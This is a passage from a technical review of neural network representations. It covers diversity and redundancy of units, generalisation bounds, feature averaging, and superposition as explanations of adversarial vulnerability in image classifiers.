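where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ on image $i$ and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The simplest version penalises the sum over all pairs. Two others use the determinant of the similarity matrix, which falls to zero when two units are copies and reflects the whole set of units together. A second penalty keeps activations small, because a network could otherwise reduce every similarity by making its activations huge.

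The best version lowered ResNet50's test error from 33.39% to 31.99% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.28% to 7.65% on CIFAR-10, where DeCov reached 8.03%. The gain on CIFAR-100 was larger when 20% of the training labels were corrupted, with the error falling from 45.11% to 39.97%. On ImageNet, the error of Wide-ResNet50, a wider version of ResNet50, fell from 22.42% to 21.75%. Its generalisation gap fell from 6.33 to 4.34 points, so most of the reduction in the gap again came from a worse fit to the training data. Four methods that separated units' weights instead of their activations gave no consistent improvement on ImageNet, and one made all four networks tested worse.

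### What the diversity bounds prove

Theorems also link diversity to generalisation. An early one, in *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks* (2015), gives an upper limit on the error that decreases as the angles between units' weight vectors grow. Different weights need not produce different activations, however, because of the non-linearity. Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2021), in *Learning distinct features helps, provably*, therefore measured diversity on the activations. For one input $x$ and a layer of $M$ units, their measure is

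$$d^2(x)=\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\big(h_j(x)-h_k(x)\big)^2$$

They assume that $d^2(x)$ is at least $d_{\min}^2$ for every input. Let $\hat f$ be the network with the lowest loss on $N$ training examples and $f^*$ the one with the lowest expected loss on new data. For a network with one hidden layer and squared error, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)\le\big(\sqrt J+C_2\big)\frac{A}{\sqrt N}+\frac12\big(\sqrt J+C_2\big)^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

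$$J=C_4^2\Big(MC_5^2+M(M-1)\big(C_5^2-d_{\min}^2\big)\Big)$$

$C_2$, $C_4$ and $C_5$ are limits on the size of the targets, the outgoing weights and the activations, and $A$ is proportional to $M$. $\sqrt J$ limits how large the network's output can be. Diversity lowers this limit because units that must differ on every input cannot all reach their maximum together.

The effect is small. For a given input, $d^2(x)$ is the variance of the activations across the units. Activations between 0 and $C_5$ have a variance of at most about $C_5^2/4$, so diversity can reduce $J$, and the whole bound, by at most a quarter. Doubling the width makes the bound about four times as large, although wider networks usually generalise better in practice. The measure can also miss redundancy, because a unit that is always 0 and another that is always $C_5$ count as very diverse even though neither carries any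 information about the input.

Laakom and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST and found a correlation above 0.99 between the measured generalisation gap and $(C_5^2-d_{\min}^2)/\sqrt N$. But they varied the size of the training set, and more data shrinks both quantities regardless of diversity, so the test mostly supports the well-known $1/\sqrt N$ factor.

### How far the two views conflict

Complete decorrelation conflicts with redundancy. In a layer of 512 uncorrelated units with equal variance, no unit could be a clone of another, and a linear map from any 128 units could reconstruct only a quarter of the layer's variance, because those units would contain no linear information about the other 384. DeCov also penalises the useful kind of copy. If two units have activations $s+\varepsilon_1$ and $s+\varepsilon_2$ with independent errors, their covariance equals the variance of $s$, so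 the penalty acts on the shared feature.

In practice, penalties of moderate strength don't seem to remove much redundancy. DeCov made very little difference to Nanda and colleagues' random subsets, and dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 had almost no effect either. DeCov's gains may therefore have little to do with removing copies. The side-by-side digits suggest that the penalty instead helps when units for different features are wrongly tied together.

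The two groups also studied different kinds of network. The CIFAR-10 baseline of Cogswell and colleagues was small, fitted every training image and scored 75% on new ones, whereas the clones appeared in wide, well-regularised networks that scored about 96%. None of the experiments above varies the number of clones while keeping the network's width fixed, so none isolates the effect of clones on test accuracy.

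### Redundant information and lost units

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measured redundancy by what units reveal about the label. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For the $n$ units $X_1,\dots,X_n$ of a layer and a label $Y$, they define

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}$$

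where $X_{-i}$ stands for all units except unit $i$. The degree of redundancy $\bar r$ is roughly the number of single units that can each supply a typical piece of information about the label. The degree of vulnerability $\bar v$ is the number of units that such a piece cannot do without. If three units each copy a one-bit label, $\bar r=3$ and $\bar v=0$. If the label depends on whether an odd number of three independent random bits equal 1, no single bit reveals anything and all are essential, so $\bar r=0$ and $\bar v=3$. Both measures can also be zero at once, when any two of three units reveal the label but no single one does.

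Gutknecht and colleagues applied these measures to a small MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of only five units each and 95.5% test accuracy. Redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch. It then settled at a lower level in the first layer, while in the two deeper layers it dipped and rose again late in training. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer in all ten runs. Laakom and colleagues saw diversity rise during the training of several ResNets. Redundancy and diversity can both rise, since units can have very different activations and still carry the same information about the label. For example, one unit's activation may be high exactly when another's is low.

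To test how vulnerability relates to accuracy, Gutknecht and colleagues removed (lesioned) single units from the trained classifier. Removing units that contributed more to $\bar v$ tended to lower accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across the three layers. Common estimates of a unit's importance, such as the size of its weights, mostly failed to predict the damage. In other networks, switching off one random unit of a layer at every training step cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold. Removing a unit from that layer after training then lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. Test accuracy with all units present barely changed, so a network can become much more tolerant of lost units without generalising any better.

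Low vulnerability doesn't guarantee that a network tolerates losing a unit, because the later layers must also be able to use the information that remains. Casper and colleagues constructed copies whose outgoing weights nearly cancel. These copies have zero vulnerability, yet neither is safe to remove. The measure may also be less useful in wide layers. In an image autoencoder with up to 2,048 activations per layer, vulnerability was zero throughout training, up to numerical error, probably because with so many units each training image still has its own activation pattern after one unit is removed.

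When Nanda and colleagues discarded enough units to lower a probe's accuracy, the drop was mainly in a few classes. Average accuracy can hide such differences between classes.

### The case for an intermediate level

Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, argue that a network generalises best at an intermediate level of redundancy. Too little redundancy leaves it without a backup when noise corrupts a unit, and too much wastes capacity. They define redundancy in general as how far a set of variables is from being independent, but in their experiments they measure it as $1-r/D$, where $r$ is the effective rank and $D$ the number of units. This measure can therefore be as high for a layer that has lost features as for one that duplicates them.

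Their theorem assumes most of its conclusion. It assumes that the reconstruction error falls as redundancy rises from its lowest values and increases again near its highest, and deduces that the error plus a redundancy penalty is smallest somewhere in between. Even that doesn't always follow, because a strong enough penalty makes the sum increase with redundancy everywhere, so the minimum is at the lowest redundancy allowed.

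The experimental evidence is four training runs of a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Bi and colleagues added a redundancy penalty of varying strength and then trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100:

| Penalty | Redundancy $1-r/D$ | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 35.6% |
| Weak | 0.96 | 36.3% |
| Medium | 0.51 | 41.4% |
| Strong | 0.19 | 39.6% |

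The rise from 35.6% to 41.4% is good evidence that the network without a penalty was too redundant, at least by this measure. The case for an optimum depends on the 1.8-point fall in the last run, and there were no repeats to show how much results vary by chance. The first two runs differ by 0.7 points at the same measured redundancy. The strong penalty also raised the autoencoder's validation loss from 0.0293 to 0.0315, so it may have interfered with learning in some other way. Bi and colleagues expect methods that learn by telling images apart may do better with as little redundancy as possible.

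### Lost units and adversarial inputs

A network can tolerate lost units and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Suppose that $m$ units all compute $w\cdot x$ and that the next layer takes their average. Setting one of them to zero changes the average by a fraction $1/m$, which is negligible for large $m$. But if an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, every copy shifts by $w\cdot\delta$, and so does the average, however large $m$ is. With a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel, the attacker can shift the average by up to $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. Independent noise in the copies doesn't change this, because the attack shifts them all in the same direction.

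Robustness and redundancy can occur together. Nanda and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet50 with one trained on adversarial examples, scoring the similarity of randomly chosen groups of units from 0 to 1. Groups of 10% of the units scored about 0.8 in the adversarially trained network, while the ordinary one needed groups of about 20% to match this. The different training could have produced both the robustness and the redundancy, so the comparison can't establish that one causes the other. Laakom and colleagues suspect that diverse features make networks more robust, but they list proving this as an open problem.

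## Neurons that average features, and the attacks this allows

A perturbation of the input shifts every copy of a unit by the same amount, so robustness depends less on the number of copies than on what the copied unit responds to. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that ordinary training can fill a layer with copies of a particularly fragile unit. In their model, each class contains several kinds of input, and every unit of a class ends up responding to their average. The network then classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but a fairly small perturbation makes it misclassify nearly every one.

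### Several clusters behind each label

Suppose that a network must tell odd digits from even ones. Each label covers five digits that look quite different, but the training labels give only the parity. The data in Li and colleagues' model has the same structure. It starts from $k$ vectors $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, the cluster centres, in a $d$-dimensional input space. Each centre has length $\sqrt d$, and any two are perpendicular. Some centres belong to the positive class (the set $J_+$) and the others to the negative class ($J_-$). Each example is a randomly chosen centre plus noise:

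$$x=\mu_j+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d)$$

Its label $y$ is $+1$ if $j$ is in $J_+$ and $-1$ if $j$ is in $J_-$. The training data does not include the cluster number $j$.

The network has $2m$ hidden ReLU units. Half of them raise the output and half lower it:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}(w_{+,r}\cdot x+b_{+,r})-\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}(w_{-,r}\cdot x+b_{-,r})$$

The network predicts label $+1$ when its output is positive. Gradient descent starts from tiny random weights and biases and adjusts them to lower the loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. The outgoing weights stay fixed at $1/m$ or $-1/m$.

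A network of this kind can solve the task robustly if each cluster has its own unit, $\text{ReLU}(\mu_j\cdot x-d/2)$, whose bias keeps its output at zero on all the other clusters. Li and colleagues prove that such a network withstands any perturbation of length up to $\sqrt d/3$ on almost every input.

### Why every unit learns the average

Gradient descent finds a different solution. After enough steps, with high probability, every positive unit $r$ satisfies

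$$\Big\lVert\, w_{+,r}-\frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\Big\rVert\le o(d^{-1/2})$$

The negative units satisfy the same inequality with $J_-$ in place of $J_+$. The number $\lambda$ is the same for all units, and $o(d^{-1/2})$ stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with $1/\sqrt d$ as $d$ grows. The biases become negligible too. Since the sum of the centres points in the same direction as their average, all $m$ positive units are near copies of one averaged unit, which is an extreme case of condensation. By the same theorem, clean accuracy approaches 100% as $d$ grows, while robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ approaches zero.

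The proof follows the weights step by step. Write $c_{r,j}$ for the amount of centre $j$ in positive unit $r$, so that $w_{+,r}$ contains the term $(c_{r,j}/d)\,\mu_j$. For a positive centre, one step of gradient descent increases this amount by

$$\frac{\eta d}{nm}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{1+e^{q_i}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n$ is the number of training examples and $q_i=y_if(x_i)$ is the margin of example $i$, which is large when the network is confidently right. The sum runs over the examples of cluster $j$ that activate unit $r$.

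The initial weights are so small that the first training step outweighs them, and after that every positive unit is active on every positive example. All the positive units therefore grow in the same way. The clusters' margins also stay close, because examples with larger margins contribute less to the sum, which slows any cluster that gets ahead until the others catch up. After $t$ steps, every $c_{r,j}$ for a positive centre is roughly $\log(\eta t)$, and the positive units have almost no component along the negative centres. Training does not push any unit to specialise in one cluster, because all the positive clusters share one label.

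### The attack in numbers

Since the units are copies, the trained network behaves, up to a constant factor, like a network with two units:

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)$$

Li and colleagues' main experiment uses 10 clusters, five per label, and $d=3072$, the number of values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. Each centre then has length $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. Because the centres are perpendicular, for an input exactly at the positive centre $\mu_1$ the positive unit gives $\mu_1\cdot\mu_1=3072$ and the negative unit gives 0, so the output is 3072.

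The attacker subtracts a little of every positive centre and adds a little of every negative one:

$$x'=\mu_1-a\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j+a\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j$$

The positive unit falls to $3072(1-5a)$ and the negative unit rises to $3072\cdot5a$, so the output is $3072(1-10a)$. It reaches zero at $a=0.1$, where both units give 1536, and any larger $a$ flips the label. At $a=0.1$, the perturbation is the sum of ten perpendicular pieces of length 5.54, so its length is $5.54\times\sqrt{10}\approx17.5$, which is $\sqrt{d/k}$. No shorter perturbation can flip the label, because the output changes by at most $\sqrt{kd}\approx175$ per unit of distance and has to fall by 3072.

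The attacked input still contains 90% of its own centre and 10% of each negative one. The attack works because the effects of the ten pieces add up in full, while the length of their sum is only the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. More clusters therefore make the attack easier, and with the same $d$, a perturbation of length 5.5 is enough for 100 clusters and one of length 1.8 is enough for 1,000.

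Test accuracy does not reveal this weakness. The random noise in each example has a length of about 55, three times that of the attack, but its component along the attack direction has a standard deviation of only 1. Noise alone would have to reach 17.5 standard deviations in that direction to flip the predicted label.

Some vulnerability is unavoidable. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Gaussian mixture models, which produce clouds of points like these), prove that no classifier can withstand perturbations of half the distance between two centres. With $d=3072$ the centres are $\sqrt{2d}\approx78.4$ apart, so the limit is about 39.2. An attacker with that radius can move a positive cluster and a negative cluster to the midpoint between them, where the two clouds coincide and a classifier must be wrong about one of them. With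 five clusters per label, every classifier is wrong on at least half of the attacked inputs. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest centre comes very close to the limit when $d$ is large, so the averaging network withstands less than half of the achievable radius.

### Earlier proofs of the same weakness

Many networks can fit the same training data, and a training method's implicit bias is its tendency to prefer some of them over others. Researchers usually credit implicit bias with helping networks generalise. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2022 that it can also make them fragile. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 2022 proof concerned attacks on the training examples themselves and assumed that these examples were nearly perpendicular, which limits their number to less than the input dimension.

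Frei and colleagues extended the result to new inputs and large training sets drawn from clusters. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. An earlier theorem shows that once gradient flow classifies all the training examples correctly with a low enough loss, the direction of the weights $\theta$ converges to a solution of the first-order conditions for

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i$$

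Frei and colleagues prove that every such two-layer ReLU network classifies new examples accurately, provided that there are somewhat more training examples than clusters. But these networks are fragile, because subtracting a single vector from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones flips the predicted label of nearly every new input. This vector is proportional to $\sum_j y^{(j)}\mu_j$, where $y^{(j)}$ is the label of cluster $j$, and its length is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ when each label has a fixed share of the clusters. Yet there is a two-layer network that withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$.

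This is the same attack direction as in the calculation above. It depends only on the cluster centres, so one perturbation works on many inputs and on every network that gradient flow could reach. Practitioners have seen perturbations in real networks that work across inputs and transfer between networks. The result holds for any width and any starting weights, so making the network wider doesn't prevent the attack. The result does not describe what the individual units learn.

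Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that with small initial weights, the units of a ReLU network align with the average centre of each class. They supported this with a simulation of 2,000 units and ten clusters, in which the units with large weights aligned this way. Li and colleagues proved the conjecture for their own setting. Their result also covers a finite number of training steps, whereas Frei and colleagues described only the limit of endless training. But it requires small initial weights and fixed outgoing weights, while Frei and colleagues allowed both layers to train.

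### Cluster labels as a remedy

If shared labels cause the averaging, more detailed labels might prevent it. Li and colleagues analyse a network with one output per cluster,

$$f_j(x)=\frac1h\sum_{r=1}^{h}\text{ReLU}(w_{j,r}\cdot x)$$

and train it to predict the cluster with softmax and cross-entropy. To recover the original label, they add up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. They prove that gradient descent now aligns every unit in group $j$ with the single centre $\mu_j$. The resulting classifier is almost perfect on clean inputs and withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt d/10$.

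The averaging attack now fails even though the network still has $h$ copies of each feature, so redundancy alone does not make a network fragile. The attack fails because it has only a weak effect on each output. At $a=0.1$ the output for cluster 1 falls by a tenth, and each negative output rises to a tenth of cluster 1's original value. Once the weights are large enough, softmax gives nearly all the probability to the largest output, and the classifier behaves like the nearest-centre rule.

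Cluster labels do not force this outcome, however. Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts every cluster correctly and is still fragile:

$$f_j(x)=\text{ReLU}\Big(\big(\mu_j+\sum_{l\in J_s}\mu_l\big)\cdot x\Big)$$

where $J_s$ is the class that contains cluster $j$. At $\mu_1$ the output for cluster 1 is $2d$, the other positive outputs are $d$ and the negative ones are 0. The loss is practically zero, yet every output still contains the class average, so an attack of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ succeeds. The robustness therefore comes from the labels together with the implicit bias of gradient descent, which leads away from this solution.

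The way of turning cluster outputs into a label matters as well. Suppose that the units are perfectly separated but one simply adds up the raw outputs $f_j$ for each label instead of the probabilities. The attacker can then again collect small contributions from all the negative clusters. The same arithmetic as before gives the shortest perturbation that flips an input at a cluster centre, for $d=3072$ and equal numbers of clusters per label:

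| Network | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged units | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Separate units, raw outputs added up by label | 22.6 | 7.8 |
| Cluster outputs that contain the class average | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Separate units with softmax and large weights | 39.2 | 39.2 |

Only the last network keeps its radius as the number of clusters grows.

### Other ways to separate the features

Min and Vidal's 2024 paper changed the non-linearity instead of the labels. In their polynomial ReLU (pReLU) network, a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p/\lVert w\rVert^{p-1}$. For inputs of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output times $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so the unit responds weakly to inputs poorly aligned with $w$.

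This discourages averaging because, early in training, a positive unit turns in the direction that increases the sum of $\cos^p$ over the positive centres. A unit that averages five perpendicular centres has cosine $1/\sqrt5\approx0.447$ with each, while a unit that specialises in one centre has cosine 1 with that centre and 0 with the rest. With $p=1$, the ordinary ReLU, the sums are 2.24 for averaging and 1 for specialising. They are equal at $p=2$, and with $p=3$ they are 0.45 and 1.

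Min and Vidal's 2025 paper proves a result with the same threshold. For $p>2$ and tightly packed clusters, gradient flow from small initial weights reaches a classifier whose radius is close to the limit for any classifier. The proof assumes squared loss and the same number of examples in every cluster. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a network with $p=3$ came close to the limit, but two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a tanh network and a linear classifier did not.

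Min and Vidal found in 2024 that networks of 500 units trained on MNIST parity became more robust as $p$ increased, with slightly higher clean accuracy than ordinary ReLU networks. These networks used standard initial weights, and their units did not specialise in single digits, so the theory cannot fully explain the gain. Their hidden activations had a larger stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Min and Vidal conjecture that the representations were more robust because they had collapsed less. Robustness also improved when the task was to identify which of the ten digits an image showed, where the data has no obvious clusters within a class.

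Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples, partly separates features. Li and colleagues tried it on their artificial data with 50 units per label. The best results came from a training radius of 40, close to the theoretical limit of 39.2. The units moved towards single centres, but less clearly than with cluster labels, which also made the network slightly more robust.

The optimiser may also affect whether neurons average features. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which one class is a cluster on the left and the other is two clusters on the right, one high and one low. With gradient descent, all the neurons line up with the horizontal axis, which is the average direction of the two right-hand clusters, and the boundary between the classes is a straight line. With signGD, a simplified form of Adam, some neurons point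 to the upper right and others to the lower right, so the boundary bends around the left cluster. SignGD uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so the weaker vertical signal moves the weights as much as the horizontal one. The theorems assume unlimited data and a simplified loss. In experiments on real data, Adam gave larger margins than SGD on digits with a misleading coloured patch and did better on several other data sets with misleading cues. These experiments mostly test changes in the data, so they do not establish that Adam helps against attackers.

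### Experiments on artificial data and images

In the main artificial experiment, Li and colleagues trained five units per label on 1,000 examples for 100 steps, then measured the cosine between each unit's weights and each cluster centre. With two labels, each unit was about equally similar to all five centres of its own label and much less similar to the others. With ten labels, each unit matched mainly a single centre.

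The averaging persisted with 50,000 examples, and when the centres were half or twice as long relative to the noise, not quite perpendicular, or unequal in length. It depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights. The main experiment used initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.00001, and Li and colleagues concluded from runs with values up to 0.001 that small initial weights are necessary. The common Kaiming scheme would give a standard deviation of about 0.026 for 3,072 inputs, so the theorem does not directly describe networks with ordinary initial weights.

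The same pattern appeared on photographs. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only the new part, either to name the ten classes or to separate the first five from the other five. They took each class's average representation as its feature. The units averaged the features when trained with two labels and separated them when trained with ten. The same happened with image representations from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. But in the ResNet experiment, the frozen layers had already grouped the photographs by class, which gave the new layers the clusters that the theory assumes. The experiment is evidence that the last layers average features, but not that a whole network trained on two labels would.

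To test robustness, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST parity and on the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, some with two labels and others with ten. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change within an allowed radius. As the $\ell_2$ radius increased, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy than those trained with two, on both data sets and on the artificial data. They also did better under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

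These comparisons support the remedy but don't test the theorem exactly. To get a two-way answer from the ten-label networks, Li and colleagues added up the raw outputs for each label, whereas the theorem uses softmax probabilities. With summed raw outputs, perfectly separated units would flip at about 22.6 on the artificial data instead of 17.5, well short of 39.2. For the full image networks, it is also unclear whether the gain comes from separated features or from some other benefit of more detailed labels.

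Detailed labels cost more to collect. In their ICLR 2025 slides, Li and colleagues suggest that large models that handle both images and text could supply these labels at scale. They also point out that people learn from much richer information than a single label and resist small perturbations without adversarial training.

### What the proofs assume

The averaging theorem requires an input dimension of at least order $k^{10}$ and at least order $k^7$ training examples, where $k$ is the number of clusters. If the hidden constants were 1, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions and ten million examples, far more than the 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples of the main experiment. Li and colleagues say that they chose these powers to simplify the calculations and that smaller ones may be enough. Their experiments also suggest this, since averaging appeared in settings well outside the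 theorem's assumptions.

The constants in the proof are also loose. When each label has the same number of clusters, the proof guarantees a successful attack at radius $4\sqrt{d/k}$. With ten clusters and $d=3072$ this is about 70, but every classifier fails at radius 39. The guarantee therefore identifies a weakness specific to averaging only when there are more than 32 clusters. The worked figure of 17.5 is much smaller because it assumes an exactly averaged network and a noiseless input.

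Frei and colleagues' result does not require small initial weights, so fragility does not depend on the units becoming exact averages. But it describes the end point of training, and a real network may stop far from it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, quantified how slow the approach can be in a network with two ReLU units, a single input number and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the most robust position, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Even when the implicit bias favours a robust network, ordinary training may not get close to it in a practical time.

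## Networks with more features than dimensions, and the attacks this allows

The attack on averaged units adds up many small changes, each harmless alone. A similar sum can flip a label in a layer in superposition, which represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. This is the reverse of redundancy, in which a layer uses several units for one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, and found that the networks became easier to attack as they represented more features.

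### Why sparse features can share dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose that a layer with two dimensions must store three features, whose values $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are never negative. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two, and store the sum

$$h=a_1w_1+a_2w_2+a_3w_3$$

To read feature 1 back, the next layer takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_1$. The cosine of 120 degrees is $-\tfrac12$, so the readout is

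$$w_1\cdot h=a_1-\tfrac12(a_2+a_3)$$

The second term is interference. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so the layer recovers all three features exactly. If features 1 and 2 both have value 1, the readouts are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the layer recovers each active feature at half its value.

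Sharing therefore works best for sparse features, which are zero on most inputs. If each of the three features is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.8% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

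An attacker can cause interference deliberately by changing several features at once. Raising the second and third values of the input $(1,0,0)$ by 0.2 each lowers the readout of feature 1 from 1 to 0.8, although $a_1$ has not changed. The most efficient attack also lowers $a_1$, and a change of total length $\epsilon$ then moves the readout by $1.22\,\epsilon$, compared with $\epsilon$ if the directions were perpendicular. When $n$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the attacker can move a readout by $\epsilon\sqrt{n/m}$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is $2.24\,\epsilon$.

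### Toy models with known features

Elhage and colleagues tested such attacks on a network that compresses a list of feature values $x$ and then reconstructs it:

$$x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. A slightly negative bias $b$ removes small amounts of interference but not the large sums that an attacker can produce. Each attack changed the input by at most a tenth of the average input length. As the features became sparser and superposition formed, the network's vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension, $\lVert W\rVert_F^2/m$. This fits the evenly spread case above, where the square of the largest shift is proportional to $n/m$.

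Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and a stronger attack. They trained 30 models whose feature density, the probability that a feature is non-zero, ranged from 1.0 down to 0.1. Their attack adds a little random noise, then takes one gradient step that raises the reconstruction error. It needs the noise because a ReLU with a negative input has zero gradient, which can hide a weakness from the attacker. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With the original attack of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

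Changing the density also changes the data, so the 30 models were not tested on the same kind of input. Gorton and Lewis point this out, but argue that it should make the effect look smaller, because sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through. They also trained a second set of models at the same densities on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable, often by more than the number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. In all these models, vulnerability means extra reconstruction error, not a wrong label.

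### Classes that share a bottleneck

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task to study wrong labels directly. Each input consists of $k$ blocks of numbers between 0 and 1, one block per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to $m$ dimensions, $h=W_ex$, and gives class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot h$. Because the rule is known, the researchers can recompute the correct class after every attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

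Overlap is not always harmful in this task. With three classes at 120 degrees, the first score exceeds the second by $1.5(a_1-a_2)$, where $a_c$ is now the evidence for class $c$. The evidence for the third class cancels out, and the correct class always has the largest score.

Four classes in a plane are less robust. If their directions point right, up, left and down, the first two scores are $a_1-a_3$ and $a_2-a_4$. The input $(1,\ 0.8,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$ then gives class 1 a score of 0.9 and class 2 a score of 0.7. Changing every number by 0.05, to $(0.95,\ 0.85,\ 0.15,\ 0.05)$, makes both scores 0.8. A slightly larger change in the same direction produces the wrong answer, although the first number is still the largest. This perturbation has length 0.1. With four perpendicular directions, the network would change its answer only at a distance of 0.14, which is also where the correct answer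 changes.

The most efficient perturbation for moving an input from class $s$ towards class $t$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

In the trained networks, this means changing the evidence for every class in proportion to its overlap with $w_t-w_s$. Projected gradient descent, which did not use the formula, found attacks with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the formula's. Robust accuracy fell steeply as the number of classes grew. With two dimensions, it fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, and with five dimensions, from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In this setting, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

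The formula may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. It depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starts. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when the inputs came in correlated pairs. When neighbouring classes in a cycle tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

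### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues placed a bottleneck before the last layer of a vision transformer trained to classify images, and read the class directions from the weights. They used the overlaps between these directions to predict which other class scores an attack would raise or lower, then compared the predictions with how attacks changed those scores. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel. Corrupted images have blur, noise or weather effects.

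| Bottleneck width | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlations suggest that overlap shapes the attacks. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend while its clean accuracy stayed above 94%. Without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay reduced the number of directions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, which casts doubt on proposals to use low-rank layers as a defence. But high correlations are partly a result of having few dimensions. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, all ten scores depend on only two numbers, so a successful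 attack almost inevitably changes them in a related pattern.

In the artificial task, accuracy under attack collapsed as overlap grew, but here it barely changes. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability is not only due to a lack of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images does fall along with clean accuracy. Removing most of the overlap in the last layer therefore left the network about as vulnerable to attack as before. The earlier layers may still have features in superposition, or the vulnerability may have another source.

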